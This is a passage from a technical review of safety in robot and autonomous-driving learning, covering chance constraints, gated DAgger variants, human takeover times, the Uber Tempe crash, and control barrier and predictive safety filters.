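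A *chance constraint*, such as p(π) ≤ δ, limits the probability of failure. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) treats the hard constraint as the special case in which the required probability of safety is 1. It matters whether the limit applies to a run or to a step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) proves that, for its method with a tolerance of ε per step, the expected number of unsafe states over T training steps is at most εT. If each of our 500 runs has 3,000 steps, as Pan and colleagues' drives did, training has 1.5 million steps. A tolerance of one in a million then permits 1.5 unsafe states on average. Reducing that to 0.05 requires a tolerance of one in 30 million.

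An *expected-cost budget* is looser. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one version, in which the expected number of steps in unsafe states must not exceed a threshold ξ, usually with less weight on later steps. Suppose ξ = 0.1 and all steps count equally. A policy reaches this threshold exactly if it crosses the lane marking for one step in every tenth run, or if it leaves the road once in 1,000 runs and spends 100 steps in a ditch. Oh and colleagues object to such budgets because they can permit rare catastrophes.

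In some cases, a budget also acts as a chance constraint. If every violation has a cost of at least 1, a budget of 0.0001 keeps the probability of a violation at or below 1 in 10,000. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set, although the two formulations are not equivalent. Wagener and colleagues make them equivalent by counting only the first entry into an unsafe state, but they discount later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a crash at the start, which is hard to justify for a car.

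Budgets suit deployed policies better than roll-outs, because many of the algorithms that enforce them learn where the limit is by exceeding it. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists several methods that violate constraints during training but produce a policy that satisfies them, so these methods can meet a constraint on the deployed policy without meeting one on roll-outs.

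Imitation learning has its own condition, *closeness to the expert*, which lets the learner act only if its action differs from the expert's by less than a threshold τ. This is attractive because it requires only an expert to compare with, not a model or a definition of failure. But Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SAFE-GIL* that staying close to an expert does not guarantee staying out of a failure set.

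A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 26 metres behind a stationary lorry. The expert brakes at 8 m/s² and stops with a metre to spare. A learner that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 26.7 metres and hits the lorry at about 11 km/h. A threshold of 1 m/s² on the difference between their accelerations would leave the learner in control until the impact. On an empty road, the expert might accelerate at 1 m/s² while the learner slows down at 1 m/s². The same threshold would block the learner's harmless action because the difference is now 2 m/s².

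*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) argues that any single threshold τ is too strict far from danger and too lax close to it. Ideally τ would shrink as the system approaches a failure state, but computing that distance requires the model that the method was meant to avoid. The paper uses the learner's uncertainty instead, assuming that experts keep away from danger and that unfamiliar states are therefore more likely to be dangerous. Closeness to the expert's action is also a poor test of safety when there are two good actions. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left and the learner passes it on the right, both may be safe even though their actions differ greatly.

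### Two purposes and four combinations

A roll-out constraint can protect people and equipment during training, and it can also train the policy under the conditions it will meet after release. A constraint often serves both purposes, but it can serve only one. A technician with a remote stop button protects the car but doesn't prepare the policy for release, when there will be no technician. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) filtered the actions of a humanoid robot's policy only in simulation, where a fall harms nobody, to teach the policy which actions to avoid.

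If a filter will stay on after release, there is a good case for training with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls the use of the same filter in both phases critical to its method, because the policy experiences the corrections and learns to avoid unnecessary ones. A constraint can be on or off in each phase, which gives four combinations:

| In training | In deployment | What engineers can promise | What remains open |
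|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No more than tests of the finished policy show | Harm in both phases |
| Off | On | Safe operation while the filter works | Harm during training, and a policy unprepared for corrections |
| On | Off | Safe training | What the policy does alone |
| On | On | Safety of policy and filter together, in both phases | What happens if the filter fails |

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tried all four with a simulated small drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The path extended slightly beyond the permitted space, so following it exactly violated the constraints. Policies trained without a filter or a penalty for violations broke a constraint in 82.8% of training steps. With the filter, a penalty for each correction and safe starting states, this fell to 0.22%, or about one violating step every two flights of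 250 steps. Some violations remained because the team had softened the filter's constraints so that it could always find a solution.

After training, every type of policy violated the constraints without the filter, and none did with it. Policies trained with the filter could also become dependent on it. With a moderate penalty for corrections, the average score was 214 out of 250 with the filter and 31 without it. A penalty ten times as large raised the score without the filter to 211 but did not eliminate the violations.

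Constraining training but not deployment is the most misleading combination, because the training record looks perfect. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles, using a filter that prevented collisions during training. When they removed the filter, policies trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes.

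They give two reasons. The first is that the filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the algorithm credits the unsafe proposals with good results. This should matter less in imitation learning, where the label is the expert's action and not the outcome of the learner's. The second reason, which also applies to imitation learning, is that the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the data contain no examples of how to get out of one. A variant closer to imitation, which learned only from the safe actions that the robots had carried out, still collided in 8% of episodes with three robots and in every episode with 16.

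*Learn With Imagination* (2023) also argues that filters stop a policy from learning to avoid unsafe behaviour by itself. To address this, it limits the violations that would have happened without the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues instead generate artificial near-collision states, use the filter to find the right action in each, and train the policy to copy it. This resembles DAgger with the filter as the expert, except that no robot has to visit the dangerous states. After this training, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter. By the formula above, this rules out collision rates above about 1 in 600.

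Wagener and colleagues offer a guarantee for the same combination. Their method ends the learner's episode with a penalty whenever the gate intervenes. If the gate meets certain conditions and the learner comes within ε of the best possible score on this modified task, the finished policy running without the gate adds at most ε to the backup policy's risk. This guarantee depends on how well the learning went, whereas a roll-out guarantee has to hold before any learning has taken place.

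### What is available in each phase

A safety constraint used in training often can't be kept after deployment, because the means of enforcing it are no longer available. The expert is the clearest example. A project can pay a safety driver for 500 training runs but not for every trip of every car it sells. With a driver-assistance product such as openpilot, customers do the safety driver's job, though they have not trained for it and may be looking elsewhere.

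At a test site, motion-capture cameras or precise satellite positioning can also supply the exact state that a filter needs, while the deployed machine may have only a camera. Ciftci and colleagues note that filters are still hard to build when the system state is unavailable.

Computing time can be another obstacle. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter needs every robot's position and proposed action. For 20 robots, it takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues give limited computing power and noisy sensors as reasons for running their humanoid without a filter.

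Engineers can also choose the state from which a training run starts. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues discarded every starting state from which their filter could not find a safe course, and the theorem of Oh and colleagues holds only if the run starts inside the safe set. On a test track, staff can put the car back in its lane and stop testing when it rains. After release, the car starts each trip wherever its owner parked it, and an emergency stop on a motorway may itself be dangerous.

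One advantage of deployment is that the policy no longer changes, so 30,000 trips without a violation are evidence about the same policy that will make the next trip. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* recommends counting violations of each constraint separately, both during training and in operation. For an imitation learner with a safety driver, the training count should also include interventions, because a count of violations alone mostly measures how good the driver was.

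## How can an expert take over before the learner does harm?

An expert can prevent a crash only by taking control while the car is still in the safe set, so the gate, the rule or person that decides when to switch control, has to react to danger early. DAgger's mixing weight β, the probability that the expert acts, doesn't depend on danger. Menda and colleagues point out in *DropoutDAgger* that the learner's action is therefore executed with probability 1 − β, however unsafe it is.

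Kelly and colleagues started ordinary DAgger at β = 0.85 and multiplied β by 0.85 after every round. If the learner steers towards a parked car on three consecutive steps in the first round, the expert overrides all three actions with probability 0.85³ = 0.61, so at least one gets through 39% of the time. By the fifth round β is 0.44, and the expert overrides all three only 9% of the time.

Raising β brings the method closer to behaviour cloning. Finding a good value on a real car is also awkward, because each value engineers try changes how safe the trial is.

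Kelly and colleagues compare the effect that constant switching of control has on the expert to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections overshoot and require further corrections. People who notice that they have lost some control tend to respond more strongly, and may end up working against the automatic system. Switching back and forth between two controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable alone.

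### Gates that compare two actions

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, replaced DAgger's coin toss with a classifier. Their method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering angle differs from the expert's by more than a threshold. The expert drives whenever the classifier predicts that

(a_learner − a_expert)² > 0.0025.

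The rule tolerates a difference of 0.05 in steering commands, which is 2.5% of their full range of −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that roughly 20% of the initial examples would count as unsafe. The threshold therefore depends on how well the first learner copied the expert, not on how close the car was to hitting anything. The method was meant to save the expert's time, so the classifier's main attraction was that it could make its prediction without the expert's action.

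The SafeDAgger experiments used a racing simulator with seven training tracks and three test tracks. The expert was a program with access to the exact positions of all the cars. After behaviour cloning alone, the learner could not drive the test tracks reliably, but it drove them without fault when the safety classifier could switch control to the expert. With this switching, the expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly without help, while a learner trained with ordinary DAgger on the same number of labels improved more slowly.

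These results come from tests after each round. Zhang and Cho reported damage per lap in those tests but not during the training runs, so the experiment shows faster learning and only indirectly supports safer training. The rule also compares only steering, not braking. If the learner and the expert would both steer straight towards a stationary lorry in their lane, the rule counts them as agreeing perfectly, even if the expert would brake hard and the learner would not brake at all.

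DropoutDAgger, by Menda and colleagues, uses a gate that also accounts for the learner's uncertainty. It runs the learner's network several times on the same observation, switching off random neurons each time. If the outputs vary widely, the network has probably seen few similar examples. The learner may act only if at least a share p of the outputs fall within a distance τ of the expert's action. In their tests, τ was 0.3 and p was 0.6.

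Suppose the car enters a left-hand bend and the expert's steering command is −0.2. Ten runs of the learner's network give

−0.9, −0.7, −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5.

The ten outputs average −0.2, the same as the expert's command, so a gate that compares only the average with that command would let the learner steer. But only four of the outputs (−0.4, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.0) are within 0.3 of −0.2. That share, 0.4, is below the required 0.6, so the expert keeps control.

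EnsembleDAgger, which Menda and colleagues proposed a year later, trains several separate networks instead. It lets the learner act if the networks' average output is close to the expert's action and the variance of their outputs, called *doubt*, is below a limit χ. If the ten numbers above came from ten networks, the doubt would be 0.19. With a limit of 0.05, one of those they tested, the expert would again keep control.

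DropoutDAgger was tested on two simulated tasks, a running robot and a car that had to find its way out of a room. Safety was measured by the average reward that the learner and expert earned together, rather than by counting collisions. By this measure, DropoutDAgger was as safe as an expert acting alone on both tasks. Ordinary DAgger and a gate with a fixed action threshold both did worse on the running robot. On the car task, the fixed threshold was equally safe, but its learner improved less.

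EnsembleDAgger also tests training safety more directly, in a task where the expert had to balance a pendulum with a motor of limited strength. A run failed if it left the set of states from which the expert could still bring the pendulum back to balance, which is almost exactly what a roll-out constraint should prevent. The experiment had six rounds with one run each and was repeated 30 times. A gate that used doubt alone had no failures in these 180 runs, and its learner improved fastest. Gates that used only the difference between the two actions did have failures, and tightening their threshold reduced these but slowed the learning.

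In a region with no training data, the learner's output is more or less arbitrary, so in some places it matches the expert's by chance. A gate that checks only for agreement gives the learner control there, often in dangerous states. The doubt rule kept the learner near states for which it already had labels and let it move gradually outwards from them.

On the running robot, combining the two rules always preserved the joint score better than either rule alone, and at one setting it also slightly improved the learner. But DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger both compare the learner's proposed actions with the expert's, so the expert has to supply an action even while the learner is in control, which suits planners better than people.

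### Fewer and longer takeovers

With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth many times when the learner's error is close to the limit. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two. The expert takes over when a classifier like SafeDAgger's predicts a large difference between the learner's and the expert's actions. The learner regains control only when the measured difference falls below a lower threshold, which was a tenth of the first in two of the paper's tasks and half of it in another. The system can measure the difference at that point because the expert is already acting.

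They define the expert's burden as

B = L · C + D,

where C is the number of switches in either direction, D is the number of actions the expert takes, and L is the time one switch costs, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

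On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger cut the number of switches between learner and expert by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger, and its learners performed as well or better. SafeDAgger still requires less work from the expert on two of the three robots when each switch takes almost no effort.

Two features of LazyDAgger raise safety concerns for use on a vehicle. It assumes that the task can pause while a person takes control, which is true of a robot arm folding cloth but not of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. During training, it also adds random noise to the expert's actions so that the data cover more of the surrounding states. On one of the simulated robots, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1. The noise gives the learner more varied corrections, but it disturbs the expert's actions just when the gate has brought the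 expert in to help.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, start from the expert's available time. The user sets a budget, for example requests for help at 1% of time steps, and the method derives its thresholds from that. It requests a takeover if either of two estimates is too high:

- *Novelty* is the disagreement among several networks, as in EnsembleDAgger.
- *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated probability that the learner will complete the task from the current state, with later success counting for slightly less.

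The risk estimate covers states that are familiar but difficult, such as the moment a gripper closes on an object. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the values measured across the states visited so far.

The main test was a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All methods started from the same 30 human demonstrations. Hoque and colleagues counted takeovers and human actions over successful training runs only, then tested each finished policy with and without human help:

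| Method | Takeovers per training run | Human actions per training run | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger (a person decides) | 1.5 | 20 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

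ThriftyDAgger produced the best learner with the fewest takeovers, but each takeover was much longer, so the human did about twice as much work as with HG-DAgger. Without either the novelty or the risk estimate, its success rate fell to 49 of 100. When a physical surgical robot had to thread a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded without help in 12 of 15 runs, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for behaviour cloning.

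None of these figures measures harm. "Risk" in ThriftyDAgger is the risk of not finishing the task, so a robot that stops halfway has failed even if it hurts no one. The budget also limits the expert's workload rather than the risk. If a learner in its first round needs help in 5% of the states it visits, two thresholds that each flag 1% of states can catch at most 40% of the states where it needs help. A safety constraint on roll-outs has to fix the acceptable risk and let the expert intervene as often as needed to stay within it.

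### A gate that ignores the learner's opinion

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl et al., 2025) derives its rule for switching control from the expert's behaviour alone. Before training, it runs the expert many times and computes a *reach-tube*, a sequence of regions that should contain every state the expert can reach at each moment of the task. With the paper's settings, the confidence level for this is 80%. During training, the expert takes over when the current state's distance from the tube's centre exceeds a set fraction of the tube's radius, such as 0.8, and hands back control when it falls below a smaller fraction, such as 0.5. The learner may act differently from the expert as long as it stays below the takeover threshold.

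In a small navigation example with walls, the combined score of learner and expert stayed level throughout training. On the other tests, four simulated control tasks, TubeDAgger's learners scored slightly lower than those of LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger on two, higher on one, and the same on the last. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of switch counts. For a four-legged robot, one gives an average of 186.5 and the other gives 10. TubeDAgger has the lowest count, or ties for the lowest, in both sets.

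The learner has no part in computing this tube, so a neural network's misplaced confidence can't widen it. However, the gate has to use the point in the tube that corresponds to the present moment. If the car waits ten seconds at a junction where the expert did not, the gate will compare its position with where the expert would have been ten seconds past the junction. Lemmel and colleagues name this as a limitation, and also warn that a tube that is too narrow turns the method into behaviour cloning, while one that is too wide ends training too early. The tube describes where the expert usually goes, which is not the same as the safe set, but engineers can check whether it overlaps with known unsafe states.

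### When the gate is confident and wrong

Suppose every recording of a pale concrete road shows a straight stretch. Ten networks trained on those recordings may all learn to drive straight on pale concrete. When the car reaches a concrete bend where the expert would steer at −0.4, all ten give outputs close to 0. Their variance is almost zero, so a gate based on disagreement among the networks leaves the learner in control.

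A gate with access to the expert's actual command would detect the difference of 0.4. SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger don't use that command while the learner is driving, which saves the expert work but removes this check. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate might still flag the bend, but it also comes from a trained network, which Hoque and colleagues trust only near states that resemble its training data.

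The gate can also share the learner's blind spots. Zhang and Cho's classifier receives the features that the learner's own network extracts from the camera image, not the image itself. If those features contain no information about a pedestrian, the classifier can't use the pedestrian's presence to predict that the learner will make a mistake.

Hoque and colleagues counted such misses in a physical test of LazyDAgger, in which a robot smoothed, aligned and folded a piece of cloth. The policy was no longer being trained, and a person helped when the gate signaled. LazyDAgger completed eight of ten trials and SafeDAgger completed two. Both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the gate did not signal for help although the learner's action was far from the human's. Three of the failures with SafeDAgger, whose gate uses the same kind of classifier, had the same cause.

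LazyDAgger's gate triggered a handover to the expert about ten times in those trials, so it missed roughly one in six of the cases in which help was needed. The sample is tiny, and errors in handling cloth do little damage. Still, that miss rate is far above the limit of one in 400 from the earlier example of 500 training runs.

A state can also be both familiar and dangerous. EnsembleDAgger treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, and Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when the expert must often pass close to an unsafe state to complete the task. For example, a surgeon who works next to an artery produces plenty of data from the place where an error is worst.

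### Letting a person decide

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the expert decide when to take over. The learner drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. On a full-size car, the expert took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. The expert had uninterrupted control in between, so the car responded normally to every movement of the wheel. The computer added only these stretches of driving to the training data.

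Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to calibrate a doubt threshold. They represented the learner as an ensemble of networks and recorded its doubt each time the human intervened. They set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these records, when the learner was most like the finished policy. After 40 takeovers, for example, they would average the last ten. They used the threshold after training to estimate where the finished policy could be trusted, not to control the car during training.

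The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, with an obstacle roughly every 30 metres. In simulation, the finished policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states below the doubt threshold and 7.5 from states above it. It also left the road 20 times as often when it started from the high-doubt states. The threshold therefore separated safer from riskier starting points quite well, but raising it by a fairly small factor caused the method to label dangerous parts of the road as safe.

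On the real car, the policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The published rates imply that the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove about a kilometre. If the HG-DAgger policy drove a similar distance, its true collision rate could still be as high as about three per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further tests.

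HG-DAgger gives no count of violations during the training runs. The method relies on the human expert to keep those runs safe, and a footnote excludes settings where the expert can't quickly recognise a dangerous situation and react to it.

### Can a supervisor react in time?

A person who takes over needs time to notice the danger, decide, and move. If this takes t seconds, a car with speed v and maximum braking b covers a distance of

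v · t + v²/(2b)

before it stops. At 5 m/s, about the speed in Kelly and colleagues' simulated tests, with braking of 8 m/s² and a reaction time of three seconds, this comes to 15 + 1.6, or about 17 metres. At 20 m/s it is 60 + 25 = 85 metres. Most of the distance in both cases comes from the human's delay and not from the brakes.

Three seconds is a realistic estimate of how long a driver needs to take back control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton found roughly this average when they reviewed earlier experiments in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). In their own simulator study, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when asked to take over at motorway speed without any emergency. The longest times partly reflect the lack of urgency, and a trained test driver with both hands near the wheel should be much faster.

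But these studies measure takeover time from the moment the car issues a warning. HG-DAgger gives no warning, so the human has to notice the learner's mistake unaided. That is difficult when the mistake is a failure to act. A learner that is going to brake 40 metres before a lorry looks the same at 85 metres as one that isn't going to brake at all. A supervisor who needs three seconds to take over must either do so in both cases or wait and risk being too late. Taking over in both cases is the safe choice, but then the learner never demonstrates whether it can brake, and the project gets no data from its late decisions.

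An automatic gate can give the expert more time to take over by predicting further ahead. In one test by Zhang and Cho, the classifier predicted the learner's deviation a second in advance, and learning followed a similar pattern. One second would help an attentive driver but would be too short for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study.

The more serious problem is keeping the expert's attention. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety depended on a person behind the wheel stepping in, as it does when an expert supervises an imitation learner, although Uber's automated system was not an imitation learner and the car was not collecting corrections for one.

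The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it was roughly 110 metres away at that point, further than the 85 metres calculated above. The operator had been looking at a mobile phone and began to steer only a few hundredths of a second before the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

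Uber had also removed other safeguards. When the software recognised an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms, and did not alert the operator during that second. The company had disabled the car's factory emergency braking while its own system drove, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

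Long periods without incident make this kind of inattention more likely, and a learner that improves each round produces such periods. Dividing a supervisor's attention doesn't help either. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. When the participants had to watch all the robots and decide when to step in, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. With ThriftyDAgger's automatic requests for help, the robots completed 9.2, even though the participants were also playing a memory game. The automatic requests were workable because the robots could safely wait their turn for help.

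### How robotics projects used interventions in 2026

Human takeovers are still a common way to correct large robot policies, mostly on arms that handle objects. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) ran HG-DAgger on several robots at once to prepare a shared policy for tasks such as packing phones. Human operators watched the robots and took over when one needed correcting, and all the corrections trained the same network.

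The next and larger part of the project used no takeovers. Up to 96 robots worked on their own while people only marked each run as a success or failure and reset the workspace. The network learned from successful runs, with extra weight on moments that resembled the lead-up to a failure. On phone packing, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Yu and colleagues moved away from human corrections because it is hard to add operators as the number of robots grows. They could do this because a failed attempt could usually run to its end and require no more than a reset. The approach offers little help when a single failure can injure someone.

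In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) began with a policy trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations and added ten hours of cardboard box folding collected under stricter instructions. The policy reached only 24%; it seemed to have learned the overall task but failed at the small adjustments along the way. The team then ran two rounds in which a person took over whenever the robot was struggling, each producing 1 to 1.5 hours of data. The human's share of the data fell from about 30% in the first round to 15% in the second. The team describes these interventions as crucial to the final performance.

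The demonstrations came from a robot inside a cage and the interventions from one outside it. Allshire and colleagues do not discuss the cage as a safety barrier, but it affected learning. When they trained on the interventions alone, the policy could use the visible difference between the settings as a cue and got worse. Any project that changes its physical protection between rounds could have the same problem, because barriers, padding and nearby staff all appear in the camera image.

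A program can also do part of the expert's work. In *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a person demonstrates a task once, and an "assistant expert" adapts the recorded movement to the objects' current positions. During training, the assistant takes over from the learner at random, much as in DAgger, but for several actions at a time. A person watches and steps in when the task is about to fail. This cut the human's operating work by a factor of nine to ten, and the learners performed about as well as those trained with standard methods.

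The method adds one fixed rule that resembles a real safety constraint. The learner may not act near or in contact with the target object, where movements have to be precise. A person marks these stretches once, in the original demonstration. Unlike a learned gate, the rule doesn't depend on the network's confidence. The assistant can still make mistakes there. In one published example, it approached a cup at a skewed angle and the human had to take over. The person steers less than before but has to watch just as much, which the human supervisor in Tempe failed to do.

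### What intervention data leave out

HG-DAgger learns only from the human's actions after a takeover. Suppose the car drifts from the middle of the lane to 40 centimetres right of it over two seconds, and the human then steers back. The new data contain correct actions for recovering from 40 centimetres, but none for the images that led the learner to drift. Ordinary DAgger labels every state, including those two seconds. A project with a planner as the expert could combine the two methods by having the planner label the drift after the run, when nothing is moving.

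People hesitate or jerk the controls as they take over, so Yu and colleagues discard the beginning of each intervention. They also train on blocks of 30 actions, about one second of movement, and normally accept a block only if a human produced all of it, so very short corrections tend to drop out of the data. Both filters probably improve the quality of the labels. But the machine is usually closest to harm in the first second after a takeover, so the filters remove some of the few examples of what to do then.

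Projects differ in how they treat the learner's actions before a takeover. Zhang and colleagues give each of these actions a training weight of zero, so the network never imitates its own mistakes. They describe two earlier methods, IWR and Sirius, that group the data by who was in control and weight the groups differently.

Allshire and colleagues kept the learner's actions. In each round, 80% of their training mix came from earlier data, 10% from the new interventions, and 10% from the rest of the same runs. Interventions made up about 30% of the first round, so each human action counted 2.3 times (70/30) as much as a learner action. In the second round the ratio was 5.7 (85/15). They found this mix worked better than training on whole runs or on interventions alone. The learner's part of a run contains much good behaviour worth keeping, but it also contains the learner's mistakes in the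 seconds just before each takeover. The mix, as they describe it, gives those seconds the same weight as the rest of the learner's actions.

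## How do safety filters and limits on policy updates work inside the training loop?

A safety filter checks every action the learner proposes, often many times a second, and replaces only the dangerous ones, whereas a safety driver has to notice a mistake before correcting it. Unlike a gate, the filter normally leaves the learner in control and changes the command as little as possible. Engineers have to supply a model of the machine, and how well the filter protects depends on how accurate that model is.

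### Cutting a speed command

A *control barrier function* is a number h, computed from the state, that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. Suppose a car is moving straight towards an obstacle and the policy commands its speed directly. We can let h be the distance to the obstacle in metres. The filter allows h to shrink, but no faster than a rate constant α times its current value:

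rate of change of h ≥ −α · h.

At each decision, the filter works as follows:

1. It measures h. The car is 0.5 m from the obstacle, so h = 0.5.
2. It calculates how an action would change h. At a speed v towards the obstacle, h changes at a rate of −v.
3. It derives the limit. With α = 1 per second, the condition is −v ≥ −0.5, so the car may approach at 0.5 m/s at most.
4. It picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the learner proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter cuts this to 0.5. A proposal of 0.3 m/s passes unchanged.

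The speed limit falls as the car gets closer to the obstacle. At 0.1 m it is 0.1 m/s, and a car that always drives at the limit halves its distance every 0.7 seconds without touching the obstacle. If the policy also steers, the closest action is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. The filter finds it by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic programme.

A computer can apply the rule only at intervals. If it updates the command every 0.1 seconds, the car covers at most a tenth of the remaining distance to the obstacle between updates. If it updated every 1.5 seconds, the car would travel 0.75 m at the permitted 0.5 m/s and hit the obstacle. Yang and colleagues prove that a filter designed for continuous time remains approximately valid in discrete steps, with an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. Physics simulators typically use steps of a hundredth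 of a second or less.

The more serious assumption is that the car reaches any commanded speed at once. At 20 m/s, this filter would first intervene 20 metres from a stationary lorry, although the car needs 25 metres to stop. Obeying the limit would require a deceleration of 20 m/s², but the brakes provide only 8. An engineer could lower α to 0.4 per second, which reduces the required deceleration to 8 m/s² but makes the car start slowing at 50 metres. A better solution is to define h as the distance minus the stopping distance, so that the filter accounts for the brakes.

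A filter can also degrade a policy that worked well without it. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that filtering can destroy a controller's stability and create new points where the system comes to rest. For instance, if the car's goal is directly behind the obstacle, the learner may keep proposing to drive straight ahead while the filter slows the car almost to a standstill. The run contains no violation, but it fills the dataset with near-identical images, as happened when Mario got stuck. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a related problem called chattering, in which the machine oscillates because the policy keeps pushing against a constraint and the filter keeps stopping it.

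### Checking a backup manoeuvre

A *predictive filter* allows an action only if the machine could still reach safety afterwards. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 28 metres behind the lorry, and its action is updated ten times a second. Keeping its speed for one more step uses 2 metres and leaves 26, which is enough to stop, so the filter allows it. At the next step, the same action would leave 24 metres, which is too little to stop, so the filter brakes.

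*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) applies this principle to a four-legged robot that uses a laser scanner to find its way between obstacles. The backup manoeuvre is to stop. For each command, the filter predicts this manoeuvre at 20 moments over the next four seconds and compares the robot's position at each moment with 120 laser readings, which gives 2,400 conditions. Solving the optimisation problem with all the conditions separate took 30.5 milliseconds. *SAFTER* instead combines them into a single smooth function that is never larger than the smallest safety margin, so every condition holds if the function is positive. With this function, the calculation takes 2.5 milliseconds.

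The filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used with their drone searches for a sequence of actions that stays as close as possible to the learner's proposals. The sequence must respect every limit for a set number of steps and end in a *terminal set*, a region where a known controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. The filter carries out the first action and then repeats the search, so the manoeuvre is not fixed in advance.

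A predictive safety filter requires an approximate model of the dynamics and a bound on the model's error. The filter predicts a set of possible states at each step, and all of them have to satisfy the constraints. A larger error bound therefore makes the filter more cautious, while a bound that is too small invalidates the safety guarantee. For a car, a bound measured on a dry track would probably be too small in rain.

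Cinun and Hu's proof has similar conditions. It applies to a simplified model in continuous time and covers the backup manoeuvre only at moments sampled 0.2 seconds apart. Their filter also assumes that obstacles do not move.

### Computing the safe set in advance

*Reachability analysis* does most of the computation before the run. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) defines the safe set as a *backward reachable tube*, which contains all states from which some sequence of permitted actions leads to a target region without breaking a constraint. The calculation starts at the target, finds the states that can reach it in one step, then the states that can reach those, and so on. During a run, the filter only has to check that the next state is in the stored set.

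The method needs a complete model of the dynamics, and the computation it requires rises steeply with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid has 10,000 cells for the position and speed of a car on a line, and a trillion for the six variables of Cao and colleagues' racing car.

They therefore estimated the safe set from driving data. Every state in a successful run is safe by definition, because the car reached the target from there. States from failed runs are ambiguous, since a car that crashes at the end of a lap may have been safe at the start. Their algorithm discards states from failed runs if nearby states from successful runs surround them, and labels the remaining states from failed runs unsafe. It then trains a classifier on these labels and penalises the policy for actions that probably lead to unsafe states.

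In a simulated race with camera images as input, the resulting policy completed 50 laps in a row after about 80 epochs (training cycles), while ordinary DAgger never completed more than ten. The policy's laps averaged 5.7 seconds, compared with the expert's 4.8. However, the classifier needs examples of failure, so this method cannot protect the roll-outs that supply those examples.

### Which action becomes the training label?

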